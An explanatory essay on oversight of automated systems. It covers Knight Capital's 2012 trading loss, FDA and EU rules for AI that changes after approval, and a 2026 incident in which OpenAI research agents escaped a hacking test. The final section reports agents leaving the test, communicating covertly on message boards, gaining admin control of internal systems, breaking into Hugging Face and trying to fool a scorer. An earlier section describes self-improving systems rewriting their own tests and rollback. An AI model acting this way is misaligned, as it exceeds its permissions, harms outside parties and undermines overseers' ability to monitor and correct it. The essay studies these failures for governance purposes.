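Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, more than its revenue for the previous quarter, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). The firm later raised the figure to $461.1 million and took a further $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position (Wagner, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, 2012).

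### What each minute cost

The harm a system does before people stop it depends on how fast it does harm and how long they take:

*harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)*

Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC did not divide the 45 minutes into stages, but press reports give some of the timing. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), reported that exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35. In *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced found that trading on the exchange peaked at 9:58, at six times its recent level, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15.

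Suppose detection ended with the 9:35 call and somebody decided to shut the system down at the 9:58 peak. The first assumption has reasonable support, but the second is a guess.

| Stage | Assumed length | Cost at $10 million a minute | Saved by halving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 minutes | $50 million | $25 million |
| Decide | 23 minutes | $230 million | $115 million |
| Act | 17 minutes | $170 million | $85 million |
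| Total | 45 minutes | $450 million | $225 million |

On these assumptions, faster detection would have saved the least, because people noticed the problem almost at once. A quicker decision would have saved more than four times as much.

Knight's rate of loss varied. In the first minute, trading on the exchange was 12% above its recent average, and by the third it was 116% above. If Knight's losses followed the same pattern, deciding one minute sooner would have saved more than $10 million, because it would have removed a minute near the peak. The failed repair must also have raised the rate. Some of the loss came later, when Knight had to sell its unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount.

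It is less clear why the decision took so long. The delay baffled other traders, one of whom told Silver-Greenberg and her colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him, since most firms had a switch that stopped everything. Knight had no procedure that told its technical staff when to disconnect a faulty system. It was also a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell for others. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) noted that such firms have to stay in the market unless there is a major error, so staff may have wanted to be sure of the cause before withdrawing. The chief executive had had knee surgery the day before and returned to work during the crisis, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2012).

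Even careful firms can be slow to shut down a trading system. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, studied Tyler Capital, a London company that took unusual care over reliability. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables it used to monitor its trading system in Chicago. Staff took almost 30 minutes to follow a prepared procedure, weigh the risk and use the kill switch. Trading was unaffected, and they would probably have acted faster if the system had been losing money. Still, half an hour of losses at Knight's rate would have cost $300 million. Min and Borch conclude that human procedures in such markets need automatic backing.

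An automatic limit nearly eliminates the first two delays. At Knight, a hard stop at $2 million would have acted within seconds. It might also have stopped legitimate business fairly often, because the account held positions from several sources. Someone has to weigh the harm from false alarms against the harm from a runaway system, but they can do so weeks in advance.

### A duty that came before the accident

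American law already required Knight to do this. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers with direct access to the exchanges. Their systems must block orders that would exceed a pre-set capital limit or that look mistaken or duplicated. The adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a broker can't easily pass the duty to a customer or a software supplier. Every year the firm must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

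Knight broke the rule by lacking adequate controls, and the SEC dated this from July 2011, more than a year before the accident. The SEC did not need to show that anyone had foreseen the return of Power Peg or had judged any of the 4 million trades badly. The firm would have been in breach even if the technician had copied the code to all eight servers. The SEC called the violations wilful, which in securities law requires only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

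Certification worked less well. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. According to the SEC, this was an honest drafting error, and eight senior employees had signed a report with similar wording. The bigger weakness was that the reviews behind the certification had never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

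Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, an amount it had lost in about 72 seconds of trading that day. It also accepted a censure and had to hire an independent consultant to examine its software and controls. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first time it had enforced the rule. Knight's losses in the market were much larger. It asked the SEC to excuse it from many of the mistaken trades, without success. Investors then rescued the firm with $400 million in return for securities that would convert into a 73% stake, according to a report quoted in the Slashdot discussion. The old shareholders bore most of that cost. Some other traders had also paid worse prices because of Knight's orders, but the penalty went to the Treasury, so the SEC's order did not compensate them.

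These consequences all came too late to limit the loss. Only the exchange could demand an answer that morning. It telephoned Knight several times before deciding to shut the firm off, according to the Journal's sources. Knight's traders and their supervisors could not tell the exchange where the problem was.

Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay on a blog about software operations, objects to reading the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. Regulators compare what people did with what the rules required. Saying that a second check would have caught the error does not explain why one seemed unnecessary to the people doing the work. The essay also asks whether readers would think Knight so careless if the same slip had cost $1,000. This criticism is fair, and it is why nobody outside the firm can say with confidence how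 Knight spent the 45 minutes. But the SEC's case did not depend entirely on hindsight, because Knight had the rule, the earlier loss and the example of its own better-organised departments before August 2012.

Problems persisted in the industry despite the rule and Knight's example. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists failings that examiners were still finding in 2022. Some brokers had set unreasonable limits, and others relied on suppliers' controls without understanding how they worked.

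### Control without judging every order

No one could have judged 1,500 trades a second, and the market access rule did not require anyone to. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of how people can control a machine without approving each of its actions. The term "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it was popular with governments that had not agreed on its meaning. The paper defines it by two conditions.

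Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must change if the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, or the relevant facts around it, change. One example of failure is an image program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, or be in a position to. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame her for what it does.

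SMARS failed the first condition. The reason to stop buying was that the customer already had his shares. One part of Knight's system had recorded this, but the information never reached SMARS.

The tracing condition is harder to apply. An engineer could have found the fault by reading the code, so arguably someone was in a position to understand it. But if that is enough, any firm that keeps its source code would nearly meet the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap when a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Knight's case looks rather similar. The technical staff could find out what was on the servers, and the chief executive had signed for the controls, but apparently no one had both the knowledge and the responsibility.

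The SEC could still hold Knight accountable because the duty belonged to the firm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that some kinds of legal liability require only simple causal control. Criminal guilt usually requires more, including knowledge and a real opportunity to act otherwise. Given the SEC's findings, it would have been hard to prove against any one employee.

Their account also explains why having people watch did so little good. A person who only presses a button when a light comes on has no meaningful control, and Knight's monitoring screen didn't provide even that kind of signal. Someone who set an automatic limit in July would have had much more control over the events of 1 August, even if they were away that day.

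### The person nearest the machine

People may still blame whoever was at the screen. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016) examines several well-known accidents and their press coverage, and compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator had little control over the automated system but takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. A company may create such a position deliberately or by accident.

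Several people at Knight could have served this purpose. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, concluded that the story "starts and ends with human error" because people failed to install the software everywhere and then failed to stop the trades, though it added that the computers left them little time. The technician controlled which servers he updated, so he deserves some of the blame, but the firm made a worse mistake by letting one unchecked slip expose it to billions of dollars in trades. The people watching the screen had far less control than he did. The SEC's order charges only the firm and does not name the technician, so legally he stayed out of the crumple zone.

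A chief executive who signs the certification can fairly be held responsible, even though he could not see the eighth server either, because he had months to order tests, pay for better controls or refuse to sign. An operator at 9:40 on 1 August had none of these options. The same test applies to the reviewer of model B. She is responsible for her approval if she could have delayed the project and demanded a simpler plan, but her managers were using her as a crumple zone if they expected her to approve it by Friday whatever she found.

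### Where the comparison with AI research fails

Like Knight, a company that lets AI systems run thousands of experiments overnight can't have people judge every step, so it has to rely on limits set beforehand and on people's ability to stop the process. The delay relation applies there too, but its terms are much harder to estimate.

Knight's losses were in dollars, so regulators could require a limit in dollars. Nobody can put a dollar figure on the harm from a bad reward in a training plan when the model starts learning from it. The reward may do no harm for months and then cause a kind of harm that nobody was measuring. An AI company can cap things it can count, such as computing power or the number of changes made without human review, but these measure activity better than danger.

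Trading also stops when someone disconnects the system, and Knight's faulty orders ended when the firm stopped sending them. But disconnecting can worsen a crash. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes, many firms' automatic safeguards withdrew them from the market, and Min and Borch argue that these sensible precautions made the fall worse. An AI company can pause a training run much as Knight stopped its orders, but it cannot recall a model that strangers have already downloaded. Outsiders may also be slower to notice a problem at an AI company, because they usually aren't watching its internal experiments, whereas the exchange could see Knight's trades within minutes.

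The largest difference from self-improving AI is that SMARS did not design its successor. The Power Peg code that ran in 2012 had been on the servers for years, and the fault ended when the code stopped. If a flawed model has already trained the next one, switching it off may leave the flaw in place. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm doubles with each generation that inherits the flaw. Four generations then do 15 times as much harm as the first alone (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), while two do three times as much. Catching the flaw after two generations instead of four would prevent 80% of the harm, compared with half if every generation did the same amount. A real flaw might spread faster, or fade as later models learn from new data.

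AI developers have more time to act than Knight's staff did if each new generation takes weeks or months to build. They can make a decision before the next one starts, and some proposals made in 2026 would require a human sign-off at that point.

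## Approving medical devices that change after approval

The market access rule limited what Knight's software could do, whatever code was running. Medical device regulators more often approve the product itself. That works for a hip implant, which does not change between testing and surgery. It works less well for a program that reads X-rays. Retraining the program on new images may improve it, and without retraining it may get worse as hospitals buy new scanners. But the retrained program is not quite the one the regulator examined, so it is no longer obvious what the approval covers.

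A regulator could require a new application for every significant change. Everyone would know which version was approved, but manufacturers would have a reason to delay improvements. Alternatively, the regulator could vet the company and trust it to handle individual changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a version of this in a pilot programme that ended in 2022, and concluded that it would need new powers from Congress. The FDA now takes an approach between these two, in which it can approve a device together with a written plan for specific future changes, called a predetermined change control plan.

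### What the FDA approves

The FDA proposed approving plans for future changes to a device in 2019, and Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a maker needs no new submission for a change consistent with an approved plan. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't win approval for a poor product by promising to fix it later.

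The agency issued its guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024, and brought out a new edition under the same title (2025) the following August. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether people or software will make the change, how often, and whether every device will get the same one.
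- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release it, including the results a new version has to achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

The protocol contains most of the safeguards. The maker has to test each new version on data the program has never seen, generally from different hospitals than the ones that supplied the training data. It also commits in advance to recording the failure and not releasing the version if it misses its target. If the maker can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it may test again, which is reasonable but leaves some room for excuses. The FDA will even consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that makers limit these updates.

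The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that plans are optional. If a manufacturer has a plan that describes a change, and it has followed the protocol and met the targets, it records the change in its own files and goes ahead. If it could not follow the protocol, it will probably need a new submission. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which require a submission for anything that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Rewriting the plan generally requires a submission too, and no plan can cover a new intended use.

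The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that makers must carry out changes exactly as the plan prescribes. A maker that departs from its plan is generally selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, and the FDA may respond with a seizure or an injunction even if no one has been injured.

### Retraining a program that checks feeding tubes

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. A feeding tube should end in the stomach but sometimes ends in a lung. The software moves X-rays that probably show a misplaced tube up the radiologist's queue. The maker has tested it only with certain X-ray machines. The maker's plan covers retraining the software to catch more misplaced tubes and extending it to other X-ray machines.

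The FDA uses letters instead of figures, so the numbers here are invented. The original program catches 90% of misplaced tubes. The plan sets a target of 94% for the retrained version, and the entire 95% confidence interval around its score must be above 90%. The new version must also raise no more false alarms than the old one, because a program that flagged every X-ray would catch every misplaced tube but be useless.

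The maker tests the retrained program on 500 new X-rays of misplaced tubes. It catches 470, or 94%, with a confidence interval of about 92% to 96%, so it passes. If it had caught 94 of only 100 X-rays, the score would have been the same, but the interval would have been about 89% to 99% and the old version would have had to stay in use. The program must also do as well with the new X-ray machines as with the old ones. If it does, the maker updates the labelling, tells the hospitals and releases the new version without asking the FDA.

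Next the maker uses the same X-rays to train the program to spot collapsed lungs, which it does as accurately as it spots misplaced tubes. The maker still needs a new submission, because the plan covered only feeding tubes. An accuracy that is acceptable for one purpose can be dangerous for another, depending on what a missed case does to the patient and how soon somebody would have noticed it anyway. Nobody has assessed either of these for collapsed lungs. The two kinds of alert would also compete for the top of the same queue.

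Sometimes the new ability is a surprise. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of an intensive-care monitor retrains it to detect more reliably when a patient becomes unstable. The new version is no better at detecting instability, but it can predict instability before it begins, which could be far more valuable than the planned improvement. Since the plan contained no method for testing predictions, the maker has to go back to the FDA before selling the monitor for that purpose.

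### Why the original version still counts

A series of small, acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. For example, a plan might let a new version of the feeding-tube program detect misplaced tubes at a rate up to two percentage points lower in return for far fewer false alarms. If each version were compared only with the one before it, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 90% to 70% without any of them failing the test. The FDA's guidance prevents this by having makers compare each new version with the original as well as the latest one, so the tenth update has to meet the same 88% minimum as the first.

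Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, the "predicate". Section 515C applies the same idea to predicates by allowing only the version that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan, to serve as one. Otherwise a company could change its device under the plan, win clearance for a second device because it resembled the changed one, change that too, and gradually move away from anything the FDA had examined. A changed version can become a predicate later, but only after the FDA has cleared it through a separate submission.

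The people who examined each generation in the chain from model A to model C would need a similar rule. Checking B against A, and C against B, would reveal a sudden change but might miss a gradual one. They would also have to keep A, or at least its test results, and continue comparing later models with it.

### Who checks the maker

The FDA does most of its review before the first sale. It does not intend to review again the changes a maker has made under its plan, even when the maker lists them in a later submission for something else. So the maker judges whether its own changes fit the plan, and it has a commercial reason to find that they do. Knight's chief executive was in a similar position when he certified the firm's controls. But the device maker has to keep the test results, and an inspector can ask for them. The FDA can also require the maker to report when a changed device doesn't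 work as intended.

There has been little chance to see how well these plans work, because most makers have not used them. Patryk Dabek and colleagues looked at AI-enabled devices between 2023 and 2025 and found that most manufacturers had no such plan. Their research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Perhaps makers seldom retrain their programs, or perhaps the changes they want are hard to specify years ahead. The second explanation would be more worrying for anybody who hopes to use the same method on faster-moving AI. Regulators abroad are still interested. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national agencies coordinate their rules, has finalised principles for adopting such plans,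 according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes a similar distinction. AI that the Act classes as high-risk must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, and again after any "substantial modification". High-risk AI includes medical software that needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to check products. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

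The feeding-tube program would probably get the same treatment in Europe as in the United States. Retraining it for new X-ray machines would not be a substantial modification if the provider had planned it from the start, but adding detection of collapsed lungs would be. Under the Act, if a hospital's own engineers substantially modify the program, the hospital takes on the provider's duties.

These duties do not yet bind makers of medical devices. The Act as adopted would apply them to AI in such products from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, device makers in Europe still follow the older medical device rules, which have their own requirements for approving changes.

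The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a computing threshold for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A regulator can check that figure fairly easily. But it doesn't reliably measure how much the model's behaviour has changed, because a little training can remove safeguards and extensive training can have little effect.

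### Paying for a product that keeps changing

The Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers compensation after harm has occurred. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products, and software now counts as a product whether or not it is built into a machine. The directive applies, through national laws, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. That defence suited products that do not change after sale, such as kettles. A hospital might buy the feeding-tube program in 2027, receive a faulty update in 2028 and miss a patient's misplaced tube in 2029. The program was sound when it left the manufacturer, but the new directive removes the defence if the defect comes from software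 or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update that safety required. Control includes being able to supply updates, so a manufacturer that can still update its product remains liable for the product's condition.

When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must also consider the effect of the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. Matthias's lift maker could therefore not avoid liability just by pointing out that the lift had learned to leave people waiting, although the directive does not cover the kind of damage in that example, a missed meeting. If continued learning amounts to a substantial modification, the directive's preamble treats the result as a new product entering the market at that time, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

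A manufacturer can avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may exclude this defence. The defence matters particularly for AI that builds AI. The relevant knowledge includes what was known outside the company and anything learned while the manufacturer keeps control of the product. The company that sold model C to the hospitals would therefore have to show that no available test could have revealed C's tendency to close difficult cases. Showing that its own staff had never looked at B's training plan would not be enough. The defence would be hard to argue because the plan listed a reward for each case C closed.

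The directive would also help the families prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose the evidence it holds, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. But only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive also doesn't punish anybody, so it cannot close the gap that concerned Danaher.

### Changes that nobody can describe in advance

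A predetermined plan works if the maker can describe a change before making it and the test stays the same while the product changes. Retraining a program on images from new scanners meets both requirements, but recursive self-improvement may meet neither.

A company that uses a model to develop its successor hopes the model will find improvements its staff had not thought of. A description of the planned changes specific enough for the FDA would exclude most such improvements. A vague one, such as "changes to the data, design or rewards that raise performance", would include them all but give reviewers almost nothing to assess.

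One possible way around this is to follow the example of the intensive-care monitor, whose maker could keep an ability it had not foreseen but had to ask for approval before using it. An AI company could do the same with each generation by freezing the new model, testing what it can do, and waiting for approval before letting it build the next one. The FDA aims to decide on a standard clearance within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker. If an AI company took 60 days to build a generation and then waited 90 for a decision, it would make about 2.4 generations a year instead of six. Whether that slowdown is good or bad depends on how dangerous the next generation is likely to be. It would certainly put the company at a disadvantage if its competitors did not have to wait.

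Medical device law also requires review at the point of sale, which is too late for this purpose. Model B never went on sale. The company used it internally to train C, so a regulator that examined only products would see only the last model in the chain. The AI Act has a similar gap because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, although its separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models extend somewhat further.

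### When the system can change its own test

In one FDA example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a group of patients, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the basis for judging whether an answer is correct) from the one in its protocol. The maker needs a new submission even though it made exactly the change it had planned, because the FDA's approval also covers how the change is tested.

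A self-improving system may routinely change after approval. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey systems that can revise the procedure by which they improve, and point out that such a revision may invalidate earlier verification. If the system has also revised the evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect only a change in what is being measured. They extend the warning to auditing and rollback. A system that can alter its rollback mechanism can weaken human control with a single revision, and the people in charge might not notice until they tried to undo a change.

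They also describe an experiment in which flawed tasks did lasting damage to a system called Hyperagents, where one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of improving that agent. The experimenters, Roesner and Kohno, inserted tasks involving websites whose security certificates no independent authority had verified. The first agent gave the second a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless, unrelated tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Comparing these versions with the original would have exposed the problem, but only if the comparison had covered security. A test of whether the agents completed their tasks could have missed it.

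The obvious rule is that a system may propose a new test but may not adopt one. People outside the improvement loop would have to hold the tests and decide when to replace them. They would have to replace a test once every new model got full marks on it, because it could no longer be used to tell which model was better or safer. They could run the new test alongside the old one for a generation or two to tell whether a change in scores came from the model or the test.

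Even if nobody alters a test, it becomes less reliable as more versions of a program are tried on it. In the feeding-tube example, a retrained program that is no better than the original has about one chance in 1,000 of reaching the 94% target by luck on 500 X-rays. That risk is acceptable for a team that tries one or two versions a year. An automated system might try 1,000 such versions overnight, and if their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach the target is about 63%. Variations on the same program tend to succeed and fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but the best version's score would still overstate its accuracy. The remedy is to test that version again on data the system has never had access to, which for X-rays means waiting for more patients.

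### Limits on outcomes and permissions

A defender of the approach can reply that the regulator doesn't need to understand the design. A hard limit of $2 million would have stopped any runaway program at Knight, including one that nobody had imagined. A plan for self-improving AI could likewise specify the outcomes a system must not produce and the actions it must not be able to take, without specifying the changes themselves.

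The plan for model C might require that no case closes until a hospital staff member confirms it, and that C stops working if the number of urgent patients without an appointment exceeds a set figure. B could otherwise design C in any way. B would be unable to change the tests that C must pass, delete the logs, or start a training run above a certain size without the approval of a named person. People could write these rules without predicting what designs B would produce.

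The U.S. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August to gather views on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper would rate a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output would do. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the idea and notes that such devices range from tools that inform patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders. A maker could presumably get lighter oversight by giving its device less freedom to act, regardless of how the model inside it works.

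Outcome limits work only if somebody thinks of the outcome and can measure it. A limit on average waiting times would not have saved the two patients, because C met that goal by dropping them from the list. The requirement that staff confirm closures would have worked better, unless they had too many to check properly, such as four hundred a day.

Permissions don't depend as much on predicting what will go wrong, but what they allow in practice depends on the model that holds them. Access to the open web might be harmless for a model that can barely fill in a form and dangerous for one that can break into other companies' computers. A permission that was safe for one model may not be safe for a later one, even if its wording is the same. The FDA's staff explained in their webinar that a plan belongs to the version of the device it was authorised with, and that a maker that significantly changes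 the device in ways the plan doesn't cover has to establish the plan again. A similar rule would help with AI, where permissions would lapse with each generation until somebody renewed them after looking at what the new model could do.

The person who renewed the permissions would have made a decision, based on the evidence she had at the time, that a court or regulator could examine. Holding her responsible for that decision would be fairer than blaming B's reviewer for not having understood thirty thousand settings. But this depends on the limits holding. If B could get around them, the written permissions would no longer describe what it could do. A model that harmed outsiders while still under development would also fit awkwardly into any of these laws, which regulators and legislators designed mainly for products already on the market.

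## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: blaming the agents or the company

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

The test was a research evaluation that did not ask the agents to design or train a model, so the incident was not a case of recursive self-improvement. But several times in six weeks, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to stop a run when agents did something strange and nobody yet knew how serious it was. People who oversee self-improving AI would face the same decision.

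### Nine weeks, from first sighting to last shutdown

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known weakness that it must use to break in. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that limit hacking by its public products, to measure the most its models could do. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other and no unrestricted access to the internet. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of what went wrong.

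By 26 May, agents in training runs had reached the internet without permission and were leaving notes for each other on an internal software service. Around that date, a team at OpenAI noticed some of this. OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone.

On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

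The agents kept going for another week, until the volume of their activity crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and switched to a rebuilt copy. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know that the message board existed, or understand what it meant that agents were communicating.

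OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and by that evening they had set up a new message board.

Agents then found the login credentials of some Hugging Face users on 10 July and were inside the company's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face dates the intrusion from 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. It recovered about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents downloaded four private code repositories. They also opened five customer datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to a Hugging Face summary quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

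The best figures for the scale come from two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, though the investigators could not establish why, so activity had already dropped a good deal when Hugging Face locked the rest out on 13 July.

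Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents that were attacking its internal systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials. They asked the company to cancel them and learned on 20 July that it had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI found out that it was the attacker. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, reported the model's workloads shut down by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

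The Knight Capital disaster took 45 minutes, but OpenAI had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the break-in on 11 July. The alert came only a day after agents took control of the service, and the responders understood roughly what the agents were doing. The weak point was the decision about how to respond, which people had time to consider. Speed only became important once the agents were inside Hugging Face, where they went from running code in one place to administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

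### What each account leaves out

The three main accounts agree on the dates of the attack itself, except on what counts as its start. Their authors had access to different information and chose to cover different parts of the incident.

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had seen only the attack and could not identify the model behind the agents or its owner. Staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the requests were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. They used a freely downloadable Chinese model instead. Hugging Face later inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test.

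Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of them were instead trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. These agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers. Their aim makes little difference to blame, since it was cheating either way.

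This investigation covered almost none of the human decisions. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to answer, all about the agents and the test. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start as 7 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from then or later.) The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how training had shaped the model, and the company's response.

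The investigators depended on OpenAI in other ways. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say they were aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 of free credit to have AI agents read it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it lied to them.

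OpenAI's own report gives the widest view of the incident and a candid account of the events, but much less information about the people involved. OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff gave the advice they did, who approved the restart, or whether that person knew about the message board. It says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

### Misaligned models or poor management

OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. In its view, several unusual conditions coincided: some of the tasks were impossible, the model was very persistent, and messages from other agents drew it away from its own task.

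There is good evidence for the claim about impossible tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in OpenAI's version of the test, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents that looked for workarounds were overwhelmingly those working on tasks no model had solved.

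OpenAI also found that training had encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent took over parts of its environment that it should have left alone, changed the time and received its reward. This behaviour became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reject this description of the incident in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. Drawing on their longer Princeton report, they call the incident a series of conventional safeguard failures for which a company can be held accountable. They count 64 days from the first observation to the last shutdown, and say managers could have stopped the tests at several points during that time. They warn that investigators who begin with the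 model's behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it".

Other critics had already made similar complaints. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talking about autonomous machines lets the company avoid blame and makes its product sound powerful. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thinks such self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

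Nguyen and colleagues wrongly attach the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June. Those figures describe the board that agents set up on 8 July, after OpenAI had wiped the earlier one, and nobody has published a count for June. The error matters because staff would look considerably worse if they had knowingly let 1,200 agents carry on plotting than if they had seen an unknown number doing something odd. The article's heading for 27 June, "Monitoring alert overridden", is also a little too strong, since the responders investigated the alert before the on-call staff gave their advice.

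Poor management explains why the agents were still running in July, but not why they attacked anyone. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. On 5 and 6 July, managers applied an ordinary safeguard by closing the weaknesses they knew about, but the agents found another within two days. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers believe that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

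Misalignment, however, explains the attack but not the response to it. OpenAI calls the circumstances rare and unexpected, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

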